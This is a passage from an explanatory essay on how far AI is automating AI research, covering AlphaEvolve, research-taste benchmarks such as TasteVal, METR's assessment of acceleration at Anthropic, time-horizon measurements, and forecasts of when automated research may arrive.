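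AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, the Google language model it runs on. According to Google Cloud, it made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, recovering 0.7% of the company's computing power. Saving 1% is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but these contributions to AI research are small compared with what people mean by AI automating AI research.

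AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions from a language model, whereas AlphaZero needed 21 million games to learn Go. FunSearch, the DeepMind program that AlphaEvolve replaced, used millions of suggestions, changed 10 to 20 lines of code at a time, and needed tests that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and spend around 100 hours of computing on testing one program. As language models make better suggestions, fewer trials are needed, so each trial can use more computing and the same method can be applied to more of AI research.

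A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used AlphaEvolve to design its next TPU chips. The system took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google made the system generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

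Others have copied AlphaEvolve's method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source versions, and a fourth, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. One company probably won't keep the advantage of having such a system for long.

People choose what each of these systems improves. Novikov and colleagues write that people define the "what" and AlphaEvolve works out the "how". Defining the "what" can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often understood what they wanted only after seeing what the system did with their first attempt. This is the same work that Simon's architect does, and it took up much of their effort.

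Once people have done that preparation, AI can take over more than the coding. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and did better than human researchers. So the second step in the table, proposing an idea, can be automated once somebody has chosen a question and a way to measure progress on it.

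### Jang's experiments

Jang gave AI agents a less clearly defined job when he rebuilt AlphaGo in early 2026, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. He chose Go partly to study automated research in a field where data is easy to produce and results come quickly. His code includes one set of instructions for an agent to improve a number, such as a network's prediction error, and another for it to run a single experiment that answers a question.

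The agents did both jobs well. Older tuning software could only try different values for settings that a person had listed. Jang's agents could notice that part of the network was barely learning, rewrite that part, and invent new ways to vary the training data. He compares them to graduate students working persistently to improve a score. When he described a graph he wanted, an agent would run the experiments, draw the graph, write a report and suggest explanations.

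The agents were much worse at choosing the next experiment. Jang drew his own project as a tree, with each experiment leading to the ones it prompted. At one point he tried using AlphaGo's search to re-examine old positions, ran a few experiments, decided it probably wasn't worth it and moved on to something else. The agents rarely asked whether a whole line of work made sense. Some faults in the system also went unnoticed until Jang asked the right question, after which Claude could find the cause.

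This is one engineer's experience with one project, and he expected that stronger models might change it completely. He also suggested training the missing skill by having an agent do research on Go programs and rewarding it for correctly predicting how much a change would help, as measured in real games. That would give a score to part of research taste, at least in Go.

### Measuring research taste

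Taste is hard to measure because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers prefer. At first, the researchers' choices matched those of colleagues outside the group only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussing disagreements and keeping only confident judgements raised this to 68%. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the finished benchmark 77% of the time, while the best model scored 60%.

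A benchmark like this can only measure agreement with experts, who may all be wrong. For TasteVal, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn instead measured what happens when somebody acts on their own taste. They wrote eight new research tasks similar to the nine-language project. The tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts.

The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in coding skill can't affect the comparison much. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing time on the chip within a limit of 120 hours overall.

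Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, with at least two for each task. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts used the same coding agent and budgets, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

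The main measure is how much computing a model needs to reach the expert's score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison if anything favours the humans, because it sets a model's typical run against the best human attempt. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123.

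GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Jang used models from the middle of that faster period, so part of his account may already be out of date.

The models' final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be right because progress on a task usually slows. Suppose an expert reaches most of their final score in 10 hours and spends the other 30 on a small gain. A slightly better model might pass the expert's final score after 15 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2.7 even if it finishes just 3% ahead. The multiplier correctly measures savings in computing power, but it overstates how much better the results are.

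### What TasteVal leaves out

*TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, separates strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal tests only tactical taste. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the questions, defined success and made sure that scoring usually took less than ten minutes.

The researchers tested how much the models depend on a score by hiding the scoring method for four of the tasks and telling the models only that some score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The comparison with experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores.

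In almost every run, the models then built their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly did this by setting aside some of its training data, but its scores on that data were often a poor guide to its score on the hidden data. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data would look like and found public data to match. Building their own tests is a small version of what Simon thought solvers do with open problems, and the newer model was better at it.

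Some of the weaknesses Jang noticed also appeared here. The best human experts measured how much results vary by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, and it seldom dropped an idea partway through unless the code was broken.

Jaffe and Sherburn had another model sort 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality. Some used standard recipes, others combined or modified published ideas, and none contained a part that was missing from the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either (20% of their submissions used standard recipes, 72% combined published ideas and 8% modified them), so the AI results aren't strong support for Cao and Yang. A task that takes 40 hours on one chip probably gives nobody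 much reason to invent, so TasteVal can't be used to determine whether AI could.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, using one forecaster's settings, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI gets better at choosing worthwhile problems as fast as it gets better at choosing experiments. Nobody has measured whether it does, and choosing problems has far less of the structure that helps AI learn.

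### When one part stays slow

The steps that AI can't speed up limit the whole, and a formula from computer engineering says by how much. Gene Amdahl described the limit in 1967 for computers that share a job among many processors. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster, those 80 days become 8. The other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it can be at most five times faster.

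| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

AlphaEvolve, for example, made part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, but total training time fell by only 1%, so that code must have taken up about 5% of the training time. Making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up for Anthropic, which would result if AI did just under half of the work ten times faster and didn't help with the rest.

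People who expect fast automation reply that the slow part will shrink. If AI also learns to do half of the remaining 20 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days and the maximum speedup rises from five times to ten. There is some evidence of this. In Jang's project, the human chose the experiments, and a few months later Opus 5.5 was doing this more efficiently than experts on TasteVal's tasks. Companies also have a growing reason to work on the slow part, since its 20 days make up 71% of the project once the rest is sped up.

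Another reply is that many quick trials can replace good judgement. Suppose a skilled researcher runs one experiment a day and one in five gives a useful result, while an AI system runs ten a day and only one in twenty does. The researcher needs five days on average to get a useful result, and the AI system needs two, even though each of its experiments is only a quarter as likely to give one.

But the AI system has also used four times as much computing power. That is fine if writing code was what held the researcher back, but not if each experiment ties up thousands of chips, since computing power is already scarce at AI companies. Thinking harder before each experiment may help, because a model that can predict a result doesn't have to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though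 the estimate is uncertain enough that there could be no effect. Models' predictions of experimental scores have been improving much more slowly than their multipliers. On the current trend, they won't close 90% of the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction until about 2030.

More trials, like Demski's retries, help only if something can recognise the good result. A computer can't yet judge importance, so if an AI system had run a thousand times as many experiments in Patel's 2015 example, people would have had a thousand times as many plots to choose from. A company could instead concentrate on research it can score, but Patel worries that people improve what they can measure, while the ability they care about, doing useful work of all kinds, is hard to measure until AI is already doing that work.

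## How fast AI research is speeding up and what forecasters conclude

The steps AI can't yet do limit the speed of a whole project, so a forecaster needs measurements that cover everything a company does. Outsiders first got detailed measurements like these in 2026.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI. It published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on November 5. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes much of the report, including a list of what Anthropic provided: scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staff surveys,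 counts of code, and about 15 interviews.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges from this and other evidence that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

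METR is confident that the company's training compute did not start growing faster, so compute can't explain the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes were important in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives AI's share as about 80%. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which agrees with Lifland and colleagues' estimate.

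Few people had expected such a large speedup so soon. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, so it has little confidence in that finding.

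Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this by saying that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would give competitors a roadmap for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves about what the evidence meant, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

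The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so progress on other work may have sped up less. Epoch AI gave the same warning about its own finding that AI progress accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. But METR notes that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects, so the figure could be too low.

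Most of the speedup comes from AI helping people rather than working alone. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. But the report mentions signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

### What "twice as fast" means

Suppose a company's score on a measure of AI ability rises by 10 points one year, from 100 to 110, and by 20 the next, to 130. Its progress has doubled only if a point near 130 represents as much improvement as a point near 100. A thermometer has this property because each degree is the same increase in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has it, so a claim that progress has doubled may partly reflect the design of the scale.

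In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same factor.

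People disagree widely about how much extra labour it takes to double a company's overall progress. Thomas Kwa gives one guess in a METR note (2026), and Greenblatt gives another in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, where he also discusses two rival estimates.

| Who | Labour speedup that would double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Kwa | about 3.5 times |
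| Greenblatt | about 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | about 8 times |
| Anthropic | about 40 times |

The estimates don't all define the speedup in the same way, but that can't explain a tenfold difference. If staff are 12 times as productive, the first three estimates imply that the pace of progress has more than doubled, and Anthropic's implies that it has not yet doubled. METR's estimate of about two could therefore mean that staff overrate their productivity, or that extra labour adds little because computing power limits the experiments.

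### Developers who felt faster

There is good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks from their project, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that the programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had made them 20% faster.

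Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, now very old models, and they knew their projects unusually well. METR (2025) called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. Newer data in METR (2026) suggested that developers work faster with AI. The trial is therefore no longer a guide to how much AI helps, but it is still a strong reason to distrust polls.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but may overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents had probably more than doubled each researcher's output, but he also described how that could be wrong. AI may write twice as much code as a person would to do the same thing, or people may use it to produce programs they would not otherwise have written, worth perhaps 5%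 to 20% as much as normal code. Some researchers may also use coding agents simply because they enjoy it.

Benchmarks that count passed tests can also overstate the quality of AI-written code. When METR gave an AI agent some of the tasks from the 2025 trial, its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. A March 2026 study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software.

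### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate. The length is the time a skilled person takes, however long the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and security to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each AI try every task six times and fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

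P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the AI should succeed on a third of 4-hour tasks and a fifth of 8-hour tasks. It should reach 80% success only on tasks of half an hour or less, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take around three hours. METR (2026) measured this task length, or time horizon, on an enlarged set of tasks and found that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the earlier set. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, so the choice of tasks affects the trend considerably.

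METR has nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. Understanding AI reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The last model METR added, in May 2026, was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and those now take people days. Somebody has to invent each one and write an automatic test for it, and then several professionals have to do it.

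Forecasters have therefore started to estimate horizons from other benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models can do tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, though nobody has tested this directly.

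In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. How low it is depends on how much work it takes to notice a failure. An AI that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average if a test exposes failures immediately, but it saves no work if a person has to redo the task to check the result.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences: a computer can score every task, none involves other people or agents, few require care with scarce resources, and mistakes have consequences in only a few. The tasks also come with complete instructions, because a newcomer has to be able to do them. Someone who already knows a project might finish in a tenth of the time, so a 10-hour horizon may correspond to an hour of that person's work.

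### Real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) measures agents on the tasks that its researchers give them. Between March and October, the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers also changed which tasks they delegate, which may explain part of the improvement.

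The results vary greatly by type of work, though the categories overlap. Some of these figures come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Code for running finished models | 25% |

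The argument from favourable structure would predict a different order. The agents did far better at communication than at the code that runs a finished model, even though tests can check much of that code and no test can show that a report is well written. The code may be harder. People may also accept a decent summary but reject a program with one serious bug, in which case the two percentages reflect different standards. Either way, how easily a computer can score a kind of work is a poor guide to how well today's agents do it at OpenAI.

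The evidence on ideas supports the argument better. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes what researchers told OpenAI about its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers on the first stage of training credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

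Some researchers complained that the agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review. One had no confidence that people would stay ahead of the agents in ideas for much longer. Two months is a short time for answers to change, even within one group, but these answers are a few people's recollections of who thought of what.

### Months of work when checking is easy

Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers an explanation for such uneven results. He argues that when software work is easy to check and needs few new ideas, AI can often complete tasks that would take people months, but that it manages much less when the work requires judgement. This finding led him to move his forecast for automated AI research earlier, even though he thinks most of that research is harder to check.

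The difference arises because an agent with a good test can write something, see it fail, fix it and repeat this thousands of times, so it can recover from nearly any mistake. Without a test, early mistakes stay in the work and later steps build on them. On this view, a model has different time horizons for different tasks. Its horizon might be months for copying an existing program, where it can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's, and an hour for deciding what a confusing experiment means.

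METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows that a good test isn't always enough to make progress easy. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The score is exact and a trial takes minutes, but The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% of speed takes roughly $2,500 of labour, mostly spent on ideas that fail.

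METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already very fast record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be chance. METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. Estimates of the horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300.

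Contestants had already found the easy improvements, so most of those that remained required new ideas, the other half of Greenblatt's condition. The contest is some evidence that being able to check results easily doesn't get AI very far on a mature research problem without new ideas. Newer models may do better. On TasteVal's fresh problems, where easy gains were still available, Opus 5.5 used computing power more efficiently than the experts.

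### From a benchmark to a date

One way to forecast when AI will automate research is to start from benchmark scores, as Eli Lifland did for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. He extended the trend in scores on METR's RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, to estimate when AI would match the best human scores. He then listed the ways in which the whole job is harder than the benchmark and estimated how long AI would take to close each gap.

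The gaps included much longer projects, large and complicated codebases, work for which nobody supplies feedback, and the cost and speed of the AI. Another covered difficulties that nobody had listed. Each estimate was a range, so a computer repeatedly drew a value from every range and added them up, producing a spread of dates. The method also allowed for AI speeding up the research that closes the later gaps.

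For example, if AI matches the experts at the end of 2026, and four gaps would take 12, 4, 4 and 4 months to close at the old pace, the forecast is the end of 2028. If AI doubles the pace of research throughout, the gaps take one year to close instead of two, and the forecast moves to the end of 2027.

The method requires forecasters to list what a benchmark leaves out, so critics can dispute each gap separately. But only the benchmark trend has much data behind it. The difficulties missing from the list are the unseen obstacles from the earlier argument, and even a careful estimate of how long they would take to overcome is a guess.

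The AI Futures Project later built a model that used METR's time horizons to set how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By then, the forecast depended heavily on METR's time horizon metric, which was about to reach the limit of what it could measure.

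In their November 10, 2026 update, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues relied mainly on their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a large, deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

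This evidence about the pace of AI development bears more directly on when AI will automate AI research than any benchmark does. Forecasters can ask how fast AI's contribution is growing, without having to estimate how well test results carry over to real work. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research in mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

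But predicting that AI will replace researchers because it speeds up their work still requires assuming that it will take over the rest of what they do. AI could double the pace of research by taking over engineering while people keep choosing the questions, and then speed it up little further. These forecasts also rely largely on the same figures from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

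Kwa's simple eight-parameter model, which METR published in February 2026, predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032. It is nine months older than Anthropic's assessment, and 99% is a demanding endpoint. A forecaster could expect AI to do most of the work in 2027 and still expect the last few percent to take years.

### The case for later dates

The strongest recent argument that automated AI research is further away is Naam's, from November 2026. He uses Google's and OpenAI's records of real work to estimate the longest tasks that agents complete at least 80% of the time. He puts the limit at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. *AI 2027* had expected agents to handle tasks lasting months by now, more than 100 times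 as long as Naam's estimates. Naam also finds that OpenAI's limit grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Like Benson-Tilsen, he blames the way people build benchmarks, which leaves out most of the mess in real work.

Naam's numbers depend a lot on the 80% standard. Drawing METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two published success rates, and treating the tasks as typically 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives these rough horizons:

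| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 131 days. At 80% it hardly moved. The agents got much better at long tasks and only a little more dependable at short ones. (Two points can't fix a curve very well, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data.)

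The forecast depends heavily on which row is used. Naam's 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take about 22 months if AI improves at real work at METR's rate, and nearly eight years at the rate in the bottom row. Which rate matters depends on how hard failures are to catch, which varies across research tasks. A failed training script is obvious, but a misleading analysis may waste a month of experiments before anyone notices.

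The company records may also understate progress. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hold the success rate down. Experts familiar with a project also work faster than METR's newcomers. The *AI 2027* forecasters predicted that this would create a gap, though Naam is right that it was probably no more than tenfold.

Short horizons also don't contradict METR's assessment of Anthropic. A researcher who gives an agent many short tasks and checks the results can save a lot of time without trusting it with a whole day's work. Naam's data are therefore weak evidence against a large speedup, but much stronger evidence against AI replacing researchers within months.

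He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. If those inputs caused most of the acceleration, AI's share is smaller than 80%, and the acceleration could end when spending growth slows.

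### How past forecasts did

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

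That is a large miss on a constrained task. Revenue is a more open-ended outcome, because customers decide what is worth paying for. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had passed $100 billion in July. Revenue reached the forecast level months early, which is a smaller miss than the factor of three on the constrained task.

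The growth rate of combined AI revenue can also rise without any company growing faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. Someone who extended the old combined trend would have underestimated revenue even if they were right about AI.

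Forecasts about research itself have a more mixed record. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. He expected that in early 2027 AI would make research engineering at the companies about twice as fast, and would succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a full day for an engineer who has little background on them. On METR's tasks, AI reached that success rate well ahead of his forecast. But on OpenAI's real tasks of four to eight hours, it succeeded 35% of the time in October, so his forecast may turn out about right.

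The accuracy of the forecast also depends on the kind of work. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would complete tasks lasting months, which is roughly what Greenblatt now reports for software that is easy to check, but more than a hundred times longer than what Naam finds in everyday research.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI publicly set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it announced on time that it had met the goal, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The company judged its own success, and it defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. In the same announcement, it reported that agents still rarely did high-level planning. Its next target, an automated researcher by March 2028, will be a harder test of such forecasts because a researcher also has to do that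 planning.
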